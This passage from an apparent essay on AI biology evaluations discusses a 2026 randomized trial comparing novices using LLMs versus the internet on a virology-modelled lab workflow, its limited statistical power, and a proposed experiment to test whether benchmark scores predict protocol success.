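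If two specialists have read the same papers and still disagree about whether a protocol would work, adjudication by a third expert can produce a majority but can't settle the question, so the remaining option is to run the protocol.

### What happened in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either LLMs or only the internet for a set of tasks that together model a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with LLM help (5.2%) completed the core workflow, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

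Too few people finished for the trial to estimate the size of any effect on completion with much precision. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with an LLM to 6 points better, and the upper end would mean that LLM help nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

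More people completed the single tasks, and the LLM group did better on four of the five, most clearly on cell culture, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results are consistent with either a modest benefit or none. The trial does make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

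By then, models were already matching trained people on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The trial shows that such scores can't be used to predict what a beginner will achieve with the model's help. A beginner may not know what to ask, may leave out the detail that explains a failure, or may contaminate the dish despite perfect instructions.

The trial does not establish that the written tests mark answers wrongly, though. The participants were not running protocols that a benchmark had scored, so the trial can't show whether high-scoring protocols work more often than low-scoring ones. It also compared LLMs with the internet, where good protocols are easy to find, so a model could give excellent advice and still add little. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

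Testing the scores themselves would take a different experiment, in which skilled technicians run protocols of varying quality without knowing how each one scored. Skilled technicians would avoid most of the handling errors that made the novices fail, so a failure would more often be due to the protocol's text. They would have to follow each protocol to the letter and write down every change they wanted to make. Otherwise they would fix bad protocols without recording it, as the scientists may have done when they ran BioPlanner's *E. coli* protocol.
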